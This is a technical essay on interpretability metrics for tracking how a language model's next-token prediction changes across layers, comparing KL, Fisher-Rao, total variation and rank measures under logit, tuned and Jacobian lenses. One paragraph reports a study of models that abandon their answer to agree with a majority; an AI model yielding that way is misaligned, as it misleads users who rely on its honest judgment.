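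KL totals aren't always too small, though. Squared distances add exactly when a path turns at a right angle, and KL has a counterpart of this theorem of Pythagoras. *Sequential transport maps using SoS density estimation and α-divergences* (Zanger, Zahm and colleagues, 2024) uses it to analyse a method for approximating distributions in stages. Suppose "Paris", "Lyon" and "the" start with probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. One layer moves probability between the two cities, giving 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The next halves the probability of each city and raises that of "the", giving 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. The KL steps are 0.115 and 0.335, and their sum is exactly the direct KL of 0.450. The prediction still took a considerable detour, since the Fisher-Rao steps total 1.31 and the direct distance is 0.93.

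Rank-based measures can be added across layers if they count differences instead of agreements. For top-10 overlap, this means counting how many of the ten leading tokens each layer replaced. A token that starts in the top ten and is missing at the end must have dropped out at some layer, so the layers' counts add up to at least the number found by comparing the start and end directly. For the top token alone, the total is the number of times it changed. The same reasoning applies to the number of token pairs whose order a layer reversed, and to 1 minus the rank-biased overlap, which is a weighted average, over all depths, of the fraction of top tokens replaced.

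### KL totals shrink with the number of layers

Suppose several models take "Paris" along the same route from 0.50 to 0.10, in different numbers of steps. For small steps KL is about half the squared Fisher-Rao distance. If the n steps have equal Fisher-Rao length, each is 0.927/n long, and

total KL ≈ n × ½ × (0.927/n)² = 0.430/n

| Number of steps | KL(p‖q) | Hellinger | Total variation | Fisher-Rao |
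|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.927 |
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.327 | 0.40 | 0.927 |
| 12 | 0.036 | 0.328 | 0.40 | 0.927 |
| 48 | 0.009 | 0.328 | 0.40 | 0.927 |

If the predictions of a 12-layer model and a 48-layer model followed the same path, the 12-layer model would have four times the KL total. Dividing each total by the number of layers would increase that ratio to 16. The other three totals approach a fixed value as the steps get smaller.

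Zanger and colleagues prove this rate for a much wider class of cases. They connect a simple distribution to a complicated one by a chain of L intermediate distributions. If the spacing is right, the divergence between neighbours is Ω²/(2L²) plus smaller terms, where Ω is a constant that depends on the route. The L divergences therefore total about Ω²/(2L). The result holds for KL in either direction and for squared Hellinger distance. The shrinkage helps their method, which learns the complicated distribution one link at a time, because short links are easier to learn. For most of these divergences they need an extra assumption in place of the triangle inequality, but Hellinger distance satisfies the inequality and doesn't need one.

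Plotting the KL of each step separately avoids the need to add the values up. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) does this with the logit lens, averaging the KL in both directions between adjacent layers as a proxy for how fast the prediction changes. In a 2-billion-parameter model with narrowed middle layers, the prediction changed more gradually through the middle than in an ordinary transformer. However, KL is not proportional to the size of a step. Xu derives that it grows with the square of a small change in the logits, so a step with a quarter of the KL is about half as long.

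### Path length and displacement

With a measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, a trajectory has two lengths:

path length = d(p_0, p_1) + d(p_1, p_2) + … + d(p_(L−1), p_L)

displacement = d(p_0, p_L)

The path length divided by the displacement is at least 1, and it equals 1 when the prediction takes a shortest route. In the invented 22-layer model from earlier, the most likely token was "the" at layer 20, "Lyon" at layer 21 and "Paris" at layer 22. Over the last two layers, the total variation path is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50 and the displacement is 0.75, so the ratio is 2. With Fisher-Rao, the path is 3.79 and the displacement is 1.81, so the ratio is 2.09.

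The shortest routes under total variation and Fisher-Rao are not always the same. Under total variation, a route is shortest if no token's probability reverses direction along it. Under Fisher-Rao, the predictions must lie in order along a single great-circle arc of the sphere.

Suppose "Paris" falls from 0.90 to 0.10 in the middle layers and then returns to 0.90, with "Lyon" taking up the difference. The path length is 1.60 by total variation and 3.71 by Fisher-Rao, but the displacement is zero, so comparing only the first and last predictions would miss both changes. The ratio of path length to displacement is undefined here, and it becomes erratic whenever the displacement is very small. It is safer to report path length and displacement separately.

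### Statistical distance and thermodynamic length

The physicist Wootters introduced the idea of measuring a route by counting the distinguishable stages along it, and applied it to quantum states in 1981. *Characteristics of the Limit Cycle of a Reciprocating Quantum Heat Engine* explains his rule for ordinary probabilities. Two probabilities are distinguishable in a given number of trials if they differ by more than a typical random fluctuation, and the distance between two distributions is the largest number of distinguishable distributions that fit between them.

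Suppose someone draws 10,000 tokens from a prediction that gives "Paris" a probability of p. The observed share of "Paris" typically fluctuates by √(p(1 − p)/10,000), which is 0.005 when p is 0.50 and 0.003 when p is 0.10. Going from 0.50 to 0.10 in stages of one fluctuation each takes about 93 stages, which is the Fisher-Rao distance, 0.927, times the square root of the number of draws. The stage counts for successive stretches of a route add up, so their Fisher-Rao lengths do too. Wootters's distance is half as large because it is the angle between the square-root vectors. The relationship between stage count and distance holds only for large samples. *Information and Distinguishability of Ensembles of Identical Quantum States* shows that with few trials the count also depends on where the two states lie along the scale.

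Thermodynamic length applies the same idea to physical systems, such as a gas whose temperature and pressure an experimenter changes slowly. Each setting gives a probability distribution over the microscopic arrangements of the gas, and the length of a route through the settings is the number of natural fluctuations along it. Crooks shows that this is the length under the Fisher rule:

length = ∫ √( Σ (dp_i/dt)² / p_i ) dt

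Earlier definitions of thermodynamic length used second derivatives of quantities such as energy. Crooks (2008), in *Far-from-Equilibrium Measurements of Thermodynamic Length*, argues that microscopic systems require the definition based on Fisher information.

In thermodynamics, the shrinking KL totals correspond to dissipation. Suppose the experimenter changes the settings in N jumps, lets the gas settle after each one, and then reverses the procedure. The total dissipation over the round trip is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions over all the jumps. It falls roughly as 1/N, so slow changes dissipate little. N times the dissipation tends to a limit that is at least the squared length of the route, with equality only if the jumps are evenly spaced along it.

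Crooks's analysis also suggests repairing KL by taking the square root of each jump's dissipation before adding. The total then converges on the length of the route as the steps get smaller. For the two steps from 0.50 to 0.10, the square roots add up to 0.930, close to the Fisher-Rao length of 0.927. But a single jump from 0.50 to 0.10 gives 0.937, which is more than the two-step total, so the square root still slightly violates the triangle inequality.

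The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence does satisfy the triangle inequality, but Crooks points out that there may be no halfway point whose distances to the two ends add up to the direct distance. Adding a stage can therefore raise the total even on the straightest possible route. In the example, after multiplying by √8 to match the Fisher-Rao scale, the direct distance is 0.902 and the two steps total 0.920. *Estimating equilibrium ensemble averages using multiple time slices from driven nonequilibrium processes* (2010) notes that this total never exceeds the thermodynamic length and approaches it as the steps shrink. For decoded predictions, it is simpler to compute Fisher-Rao directly.

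#### From physics to layers

*PermaFrost-Attack* (2026) applies the definition to language models. The thermodynamic length at a position is the sum of the Fisher-Rao distances between the predictions of successive layers. If we average each layer's distance over many prompts, the averages add up to the average length, so every layer has a definite share of the total.

The formula for thermodynamic length can be applied to a transformer's layers, but without its physical interpretation. In a gas, the length sets a minimum on the energy a slow change wastes, whereas a transformer layer normally does the same amount of computation whether its step is large or small. Pragya AI's *The nDNA*, a project page that compares 15 models, nevertheless describes thermodynamic length as cumulative "epistemic work". Its numbers are also hard to interpret, because a cumulative length can't decrease, yet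 the length in an illustrative table for layers 20 to 30 falls at six of the ten transitions.

### Many small changes look like one large detour

Path length has no sign, so a layer that raises the probability of "Paris" by 0.10 and one that lowers it by 0.10 both add to the total. Changes in a token's log-odds keep their sign and add exactly. In the two-step example, each step was −ln 3 and the total was −ln 9. If later layers returned the log-odds to their starting value, all the changes would sum to zero.

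Small fluctuations accumulate in a path length because steps in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose the probability of "Paris" alternates between 0.50 and 0.52 for 40 layers. The total variation path is 40 × 0.02 = 0.80, the same as if the probability had dropped from 0.50 to 0.10 and recovered. The Fisher-Rao paths are also similar, at 1.60 and 1.85. Yet only the drop and recovery would be worth investigating. KL separates the two cases better because it grows roughly with the square of a small step, so it totals 0.03 for the fluctuation and 0.88 for the drop and recovery. The largest single step would separate them just as well, and it wouldn't depend on the number of layers.

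Fluctuation also makes path lengths less reliable for comparing models of different depth. Fisher-Rao and total variation lengths converge as a smooth path is divided into smaller steps, but a 48-layer model doesn't necessarily follow a 12-layer model's path in smaller steps. If every layer adds some jitter, more layers make the path longer. Even within one model, decoding the state between a layer's attention and its perceptron adds a point to the path, which by the triangle inequality either lengthens the path or leaves its length unchanged.

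Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025) provide a baseline for this effect in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, although they measured internal states rather than decoded predictions. They took the paths of words through BERT and related models, kept the length of each step and replaced its direction with a random one. The average ratio of path length to displacement for these random paths was 2.39 in a model with 6 layers, 3.42 with 12 and 4.72 with 24, just below the square roots of 6, 12 and 24. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random steps are nearly at right angles to each other, so n equal steps end only about √n step lengths from the start, and the ratio rises with depth by chance alone.

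The real paths had higher ratios in all 12 models, for example 5.29 in the 12-layer BERT and 10.07 in the 24-layer one, though in one version of DeBERTa the ratio was only slightly higher, at 2.71 against 2.63. Di Sipio and colleagues interpret the excess as evidence of curvature. A simpler description is that later steps partly undid earlier ones, which makes the displacement smaller than it would be if the steps had random directions.

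Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* that training makes paths straighter. They rescaled every step to length 1 before computing the ratio, which averaged 6.54 in large language models with random initial weights and 4.25 after training. The first figure is about what 43 steps at right angles to one another would give. The finding is compatible with the BERT results, because the models differ and the rescaling gives small and large steps equal influence. The comparison shows that the ratio depends heavily on choices that have little to do with the path itself.

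The angle between successive steps can help distinguish a steady drift from a zigzag of the same length. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) measured length and angle for internal states in three models with 12, 22 and 28 layers. The average turn was 0.71 to 0.83 radians for reasoning and analogy prompts, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for prompts that differed only in wording. In the invented examples, the fluctuating prediction reverses direction after every layer, while the detour reverses only once. Neither angle nor length shows which answers became more or less likely.

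## What do the measures show in real models, and how much of it comes from the readout?

On ordinary inputs, a model's top choice often settles in the early or middle layers, while the KL divergence from the final output keeps falling until the end. This gap comes partly from what the layers do and partly from the lens, because comparing intermediate predictions requires choosing how to decode them.

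### When the top choice settles before the probabilities

The clearest case comes from protein models, which predict amino acids much as a language model predicts words. *From Words to Amino Acids* tests 26 of these models, from seven families, on 40 protein sequences. It decodes every layer with a tuned lens and compares the result with the final output by KL divergence and top-1 overlap. It measures overlap only for the top choice because the vocabulary has only about 20 amino acids. Top-1 overlap was often high from the early layers and then roughly level, while KL fell mainly in the late layers.

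Late changes in confidence alone can produce this pattern. For example, suppose the final output gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "Lyon" 0.08 and "the" 0.02, and earlier layers have the same logits scaled down.

| Size of logits relative to the final layer | Paris | Lyon | the | KL(final‖layer) | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.351 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.129 | 1 |
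| 75% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.026 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

These layers sharpen the distribution, as lowering the temperature would. The tokens are already in their final order in the first row, so every rank-based measure shows full agreement from the start, while KL is still large.

This explanation doesn't cover all of the protein results. In the larger versions of ESM2, the family that the study presents in most detail, the match rate rose most in the final layers, so those layers were changing top choices as well as confidence. Individual choices can also still be changing when the match rate is flat, because the rate is an average. For example, 70% of choices could match at layer 10 and a different 70% at layer 20.

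*Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) examines when each place in a prediction's token ranking settles, meaning that the same token holds that place through all remaining layers. Using the logit lens on 60,000 tokens of news text, the paper found that the top five places in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, tend to settle in order from first to fifth. The analysis included only token positions where first place settled within the first 85% of the layers, so the result applies only to those positions and doesn't show how common such early settling is.

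Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through separate tasks, choosing the top-ranked token, then the second-ranked, and so on. However, they found the same order, down to fourth place, in a GPT2-XL with random weights, so training can't be the whole explanation. The definition of settling also favours this order. If two tokens swap first and second place, both places change at once. Second place can settle before first only if a token moves from third or lower straight to first while the second-place token stays where it is. Their statistic counts ties as disagreements, but that removes only part of this advantage.

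They also tested the idea by transplanting internal states between two positions in a text that had the same final top token, which settled much earlier at one position than at the other. The top token often settled at the point of insertion when the inserted state came from after the early settling, but almost never when it came from before. This fits their account, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the later states already had the shared token in first place and it stayed there.

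The lower ranks contain useful information that top-1 overlap misses. When GPT2-XL's top choice was wrong, its second choice was the correct next word 32% of the time if second place had settled at least seven layers before the output, but only 17% of the time if it settled in the last layer.

### Early settling depends on the token

In language models, the top-ranked token at the first layers usually changes by the final layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B as the models continued passages from Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer, but only about a third at the final layer. By the final layer, about 80% of the early predictions of these frequent tokens had changed, as had nearly all of the early predictions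 of rare tokens. The contrast with the protein models may partly reflect vocabulary size, since a rough guess among 20 amino acids is right far more often than one among 50,000 tokens.

The layer at which a token first ranks top also varies widely with the kind of token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first ranked top at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Single-token factual answers first ranked top at about layer 15 in Pythia and 20 in Llama3, but the first token of a longer answer did so at about layer 25 in both. The later tokens of an answer ranked top at earlier layers. In Pythia's three-token answers, the averages for the first, second and third tokens were about layers 27, 20 and 12. A depth profile averaged over a whole text therefore depends on its mix of function words, names and word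 endings, and two texts can give different profiles even if the model processes each kind of token the same way in both.

Rank-based measures can also disagree with one another. Gupta and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, the option letters reached the top ranks by the middle layers, but which letter ranked first kept changing after that. Top-4 overlap would therefore suggest that the prediction had settled, while top-1 overlap would show it still changing.

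Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, found similar instability by tracking the answer margin in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across 9,000 trajectories on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the largest group was correct but unstable. It is therefore a poor default to assume that predictions settle early on questions where several answers compete.

### What a single number leaves out

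All the measures compared so far reduce a step to one number, which discards its direction. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Tracing Logit Trajectories Across Layer Depth*, keep the direction by recording each layer's update as a vector of the changes in every token's logit. They combine these vectors over a dataset and measure, for example, how coherent the updates are and how far they rotate from layer to layer. Across six languages and five tasks, they report consistent patterns with depth that measures of divergence and similarity often obscure.

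A layer that consistently favours a token can have the same average total variation and KL as one that does not. Suppose a comma has a probability of 0.50 before a layer. One layer triples its odds on every prompt, raising the probability to 0.75. Another triples the odds on half of the prompts and divides them by three on the other half, so the probability becomes 0.75 or 0.25. Both layers have a total variation of 0.25 and a KL(p‖q) of 0.144 on every prompt. The vectors of log-odds changes distinguish them, because the comma's average change is 1.10 for the first layer and zero for the second.

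Vectors of raw logit changes have the weakness that Xu demonstrated for logit distance: thousands of implausible tokens can dominate them. Belrose and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token when they compare the directions of two updates:

⟨u, v⟩ = Σ w_i (u_i − ū)(v_i − v̄)

Here u_i and v_i are the changes in token i's log probability under the two updates, w_i is the token's weight, and ū and v̄ are the weighted averages of those changes. A positive result means the updates point in broadly the same direction. Belrose and colleagues use the final output probabilities as weights. If the weights are instead the probabilities just before a small update, the product of that update with itself is about twice its KL divergence. The vector then weights tokens as KL does and also keeps the direction of the change.

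Other studies take several measurements of the path that a model's internal states follow. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses eleven features per layer, including the angle between successive updates and the ratio of displacement to path length. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) found that four measurements peaked at different layers in image models. A layer could move the internal states a long way while barely changing how they relate to one another, or move them only modestly while making the correct class easier to identify. These results concern internal states, but the same problem applies to decoded predictions, where the layer that produces the most change may not have the largest effect on the answer.

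### The logit lens favours some tokens

The logit lens needs no training, so it can't learn a bias from a training set, but it applies the unembedding to states that the model never normally decodes. Belrose and colleagues tested whether this distorts the overall frequency of tokens. They averaged the lens's predictions and the model's final outputs over the same large sample of text, then computed the KL divergence of the first average from the second. If the lens were unbiased in this sense, the two averages would match, even if individual predictions differed.

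For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's bias, measured as a divergence, was about 4 to 5 bits (2.8 to 3.5 nats), even though the lens was modified to keep the model's last layer in place. The same divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size, is only 0.0068 bits. A bias of 4 to 5 bits means that the lens gives the tokens the model favours only about a sixteenth to a thirty-second of their usual probability, as a weighted geometric average.

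The bias sets a minimum for the KL values in a depth profile. Because KL is convex,

average of KL(final‖layer) ≥ KL(average final‖average layer)

At a layer where the lens has a bias of 4 bits, the average KL from the final output is at least 4 bits, even if the state already contains everything needed for the answer. In GPT-Neo, the bias lasted until the very end of the network. This makes the last steps look very large, although part of the change is only the lens losing its bias.

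Rank-based measures have the same problem. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Top-1 overlap with the model's output would be low in those layers and rise sharply once the lens stopped ranking the input token first.

Gupta and colleagues show that the choice of lens can greatly affect the predictions read from early layers. Their tuned lenses mostly gave very frequent tokens such as "the", while the logit lens mostly gave tokens outside the thousand most frequent. Any measure of change between these layers would therefore be applied to very different predictions depending on the lens.

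### The tuned lens forecasts the output

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens is much less biased and predicts text better than the logit lens at every depth. It does this by learning to predict the model's final output, which affects what its values mean.

They train the lens to make the average of KL(final‖lens) as small as possible. If the lens could be any function of the internal state h, the best one would be

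lens(h) = average of the final outputs that follow state h

Suppose that, at a middle layer, a lens must give the same output for two kinds of prompt. The model's final output gives "Paris" 0.90 and "Lyon" 0.10 after 60% of these prompts, and the reverse after the other 40%. A lens trained on KL does best by giving "Paris" the average probability, 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.58, though an affine map can only approximate such averages. The model then looks undecided at that layer, even though its final output always gives one of the two cities 0.90.

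A lens trained to minimise total variation would instead do best by assigning "Paris" a probability of 0.90. The next table compares the two on the same prompts.

| Lens trained to minimise | Probability of "Paris" | Average KL(final‖lens) | Average total variation | Top choice matches output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.58 | 0.355 | 0.384 | 60% |
| Total variation | 0.90 | 0.703 | 0.320 | 60% |

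Each lens does better on the measure it was trained on. The tuned lens is trained on KL, so using it to compare measures by how early or how smoothly they approach zero favours KL. The late fall in KL in the protein models may also come from the lens getting better at predicting the model's output, rather than from the late layers adjusting confidence.

The same ambiguity affects the frequent tokens predicted in early layers. When a state gives the lens almost no information about the next word, the lens's best forecast is close to the overall frequency of each token, so "the" often ranks first. Gupta and colleagues argue that these predictions come from the model. Their evidence is that their tuned lens gives frequent tokens about the same average probability in early layers as the final output does. But training should produce this match whatever the state contains. They also trained a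 lens with the influence of "the" on the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top choice in early layers. This makes a simple training artefact less likely, but doesn't show whether the predictions come from the model or only from the lens.

#### Corrections that the lens may hide

The tuned lens adds a learned constant to the state because the contributions of later layers may not average to zero. This constant helps remove the logit lens's bias, but it could also hide real changes that the late layers make to the prediction.

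Suppose the last layer quadruples the odds of "Paris" against "Lyon" on every input. Just before that layer, the logit lens gives "Paris" 0.40 and "Lyon" 0.60, and the final output gives them 0.73 and 0.27. The top answer changes, and the total variation between the two distributions is 0.33. A tuned lens can learn this correction and apply it one layer early, so that "Paris" gets 0.73 both before and after the last layer and the measured change is zero.

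That result is useful for forecasting the output from the earlier state, but not for finding out what the last layer did. The claim that a tuned lens hides the last layer's correction is inferred from how the lens works. A direct test would build a known correction into a late layer, train a tuned lens on the altered model, and check whether the correction's step disappears.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. On the earlier question about Dallas, for example, the lens might show "Austin" while the internal state still represents "Texas". Lioubashevski and colleagues similarly object that a lens trained to match the output could obscure changes among lower-ranked tokens.

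Some late changes still show up under a tuned lens. The lens learns what usually happens in its training text, so it is unlikely to learn a correction that occurs only on unusual prompts. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts with incorrect worked examples. Under the tuned lens, accuracy still peaked in earlier layers and then fell to chance at the output.

Training the lens on an earlier version of the model may help when the suspected correction comes from fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On a set of chat conversations, it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna. A lens trained on the earlier model can't have learned a correction that only the fine-tuned model makes, so the correction should remain visible as a step.

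### What the Jacobian lens does and doesn't predict

The Jacobian lens also replaces the later layers with a matrix, but it doesn't learn that matrix by matching the output. For each layer ℓ,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers a thousand prompts and all pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t. The readout is softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)). *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, and that the two lenses agree at the last layer.

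The softmax turns the lens's output into a probability distribution, but below the last layer these values are not estimates of next-token probabilities, because they include effects on later positions. The lens also uses only Jh, whereas a linear approximation of the later layers around a typical state h* would be f(h*) + J(h − h*), so the lens omits the constant term f(h*) − Jh*. It isn't built to make its probabilities match how often the model produces each word. The KL divergence between this readout and the model's output doesn't measure how far an intermediate next-token prediction is from the final one.

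*Verbalizable Representations* mostly reads the lens by rank, either reporting the highest-scoring words or checking whether a given word is first or in the top ten. Sometimes it uses the score of a single chosen word. One example shows why a depth profile of probabilities would mislead. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word was "orange" over a range of layers. In the last few layers, it switched to "edly", the rest of the word being copied. Any measure of change would show a large step there, but the model's next token was going to be "edly" all along. The earlier "orange" readouts showed something else that the state represented.

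*Silent Dissent* (2026) uses ranks in a more controlled way. It studies models that give in to a majority's answer and tests whether an intermediate fact behind their original answer is still present. For each layer in a preselected range, it checks whether a word for that fact is among the lens's top 100 tokens, then subtracts the result for an unrelated control. The control is needed because a lens may rank some common words highly whatever the prompt. For Gemma, the researchers fitted the main lens to the instruction-tuned model and used a lens fitted to the base model as a second readout.

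#### Tests of the lens

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic invited, includes a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer's team fitted the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens. Tests with multilingual prompts and misspelled words worked. Swapping concepts also changed what the model reported, though the effect was weak. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which the reviewer thinks could be because of mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. On questions that required an intermediate fact, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate fact, so that test gave little evidence that the lens had found a separate step.

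The review also notes that in the original paper's tests, versions of the Jacobian lens limited to the current position beat the logit lens only mildly, and most of the advantage came from including later positions. This advantage helps with finding concepts a model may mention later, but it is a much weaker reason to prefer the lens for measuring changes in the next-token prediction. The reviewer expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses but to produce many false positives.

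How much the lenses differ depends on the model and the state. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) asked models to think of a sport without naming it. In one model, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54 at layer 42, while the logit lens showed punctuation fragments at about 0.001 for the same state. In another, Huginn-0125, the logit lens showed the right word weakly and the Jacobian lens showed it clearly. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate each model's typical pattern, so the examples don't show how often the lenses differ this much.

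The average over positions may also add noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the strongest effects are concentrated at nearby positions and at a few particular ones, and proposes building the lens from only those position pairs. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that sorts a layer's states into eight clusters and computes a separate average for each. Either change could give the same state a different ranking, so a reported rank needs a full description of the lens used.

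### Repeating the comparison under two readouts

Even a measure that uses only the top token can give opposite results under different lenses. Belrose and colleagues computed the prediction depth, the layer after which the top choice stops changing, of exam-style questions for Pythia 12B. They then checked whether the model had learned questions with greater depth later in training. On a task about duplicate questions, the rank correlation was 0.585 under the tuned lens and −0.340 under the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of eleven tasks, but on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the logit lens gave the higher one, 0.347 against 0.156.

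A comparison of measures should therefore be repeated with a second lens on the same prompts. To test whether ranks settle before probabilities, a researcher can compute top-1 overlap and KL at every layer with both the logit lens and a tuned lens. This pair is useful because the logit lens can add a false late change when its bias disappears, whereas the tuned lens can hide a real one. If ranks settle first under both lenses, the finding is much less likely to be an artefact, but if they do so under only one, the researcher can't yet attribute the gap to the model.

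*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can help explain closed ones, repeated an analysis of depth with tuned lenses on the same 100 prompts and found little difference from the logit lens. However, this check used a single training run and only some of the layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* used the tuned lens for protein sequences and the logit lens for inputs that included protein structure. KL fell and top-1 overlap rose towards the output with both lenses, but the paper didn't compare them on the same inputs.

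Both lenses could still be wrong, because they decode the same state through the same unembedding. A more independent test is to change the state and see how the model answers. Gupta and colleagues took the state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it at the same layer of a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with an option letter when the insertion was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a later one. In three of the four models, this switch happened close to the layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options in the top ranks. In Llama3-8B, the lens's estimate was too late, because "neutral" and a lower-case option letter took some of those ranks.

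## Which measure best shows a late reversal of an answer?

To judge how well a measure shows late reversals, we need a definition that settles whether a given trajectory contains one. Take two answers, A and B. Their answer margin after layer ℓ is

m_ℓ = ln(p_ℓ(A) / p_ℓ(B))

The margin is positive while A leads and negative while B leads. A trajectory contains a late reversal from A to B if it meets these conditions:

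- The margin is at least μ for k or more layers in a row.
- That lead ends in the last third of the layers.
- The margin at the output is −μ or lower.

The examples below use μ = ln 2 (about 0.69, or odds of 2 to 1) and k = 3. Other values are defensible, but researchers should fix them before looking at any trajectories, because adjusting them afterwards can make almost any small fluctuation count as a reversal. Requiring a lead to last several layers excludes brief ones. In the invented 22-layer model, "Lyon" was ahead of "Paris" only at layer 21, so its fall at layer 22 is not a late reversal.

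The softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, so the margin is the difference between the two logits. Multiplying all logits by a positive number changes the size of the margin but not its sign. A lens that only overstates or understates the model's confidence therefore still shows the right leader, but a lens biased towards particular tokens, as the logit lens often is, may show the wrong one.

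### A swap and a sharpening step of the same size

Suppose a layer starts from the same prediction as the earlier sharpening step, with "Paris" at 0.60, "Lyon" at 0.30, and "the" and "a" at 0.05 each. It swaps the probabilities of the top two answers, so "Paris" falls to 0.30 and "Lyon" rises to 0.60.

| Measure | Swap | Sharpening step |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hellinger | 0.227 | 0.256 |
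| Fisher-Rao | 0.644 | 0.728 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.208 | 0.314 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.208 | 0.227 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.051 | 0.064 |
| Logit distance | 0.98 | 1.68 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Answer margin | +0.69 → −0.69 | +0.69 → +2.42 |

The top-1 overlap and the sign of the margin distinguish the swap, which changes the answer, from the sharpening step, which doesn't. Every distance and divergence in the table is at least as large for the sharpening step, so any threshold low enough to flag the swap would flag the sharpening step too. Adding the steps up into a path length doesn't help, because the steps have no sign.

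A distance can still rule out a change in the top token. "Lyon" starts 0.30 below "Paris", and moving probability directly from "Paris" to "Lyon" closes the gap by twice the amount moved, so "Lyon" can't catch up unless at least 0.15 moves. In general, the top token can't change if the total variation of a step is less than half the gap between the top two probabilities. A larger total variation doesn't show that the top token changed, since the sharpening step moved twice the minimum but moved it toward "Paris".

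### Rank reacts to changes too small to matter

Now suppose "Paris" has 0.401 and "Lyon" 0.399, and the next layer exchanges the two values. The total variation is 0.002 and the KL divergence is 0.00001, but the top-1 overlap falls from 1 to 0, as it did for the swap.

Numerical noise alone can cause a change this small. *Semantic Gravity Wells* ran 250 prompts through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in different batches, which should make no difference to the output. In bfloat16, the next-token probabilities differed by a median of 0.003, and in one case by 0.18. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compared text that a model generated with and without a cache of its earlier computations. When the numerical differences began to change the text depended on how close the model was to a tie, not on the size of the KL divergence.

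Rank also attributes a reversal entirely to the layer that completes it. If one layer lowers the margin from +3 to +0.1 and the next lowers it to −0.1, rank changes only at the second. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) raises this objection for activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. It generally recommends continuous measures because ranks and accuracy can miss partial changes. It accepts discrete measures for confirming a hypothesis, where the question may be whether the model gets the answer right.

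### Combining a change of sign with a minimum size

The definition of a late reversal already excludes near ties by requiring a margin of at least μ both before and after the reversal. But the margin depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it can change sign even when the model would hardly ever give either answer. A combined rule should also require A and B to have a total probability of at least s, both during the lead and at the output.

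These thresholds guarantee a minimum total variation. If A leads B by odds of at least 2 to 1 and they hold a share s, then A is ahead by at least s/3. At the output it is behind by at least s/3. The difference between them has changed by at least 2s/3, and the total variation is at least half of that:

TV ≥ s/3

For a general μ, the factor 1/3 becomes (e^μ − 1)/(e^μ + 1). In the swap, s is 0.90 and the total variation is exactly 0.30, the smallest possible for a reversal with those odds and that share.

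The next table shows the results of applying the combined rule with s = 0.50 to five changes, assuming that the starting prediction had lasted for three layers. The margin is always that of "Paris" over "Lyon".

| Change | Margin | Total variation | New top token? | Rule flags it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | +0.69 → −0.69 | 0.30 | yes | yes |
| Sharpening | +0.69 → +2.42 | 0.30 | no | no |
| Near tie | +0.005 → −0.005 | 0.002 | yes | no |
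| Swap at one and two in a million | +0.69 → −0.69 | 0.000001 | no | no |
| Both answers fall to a tenth and "I" rises from almost 0 to 0.90 | +0.69 → +0.69 | 0.90 | yes | no |

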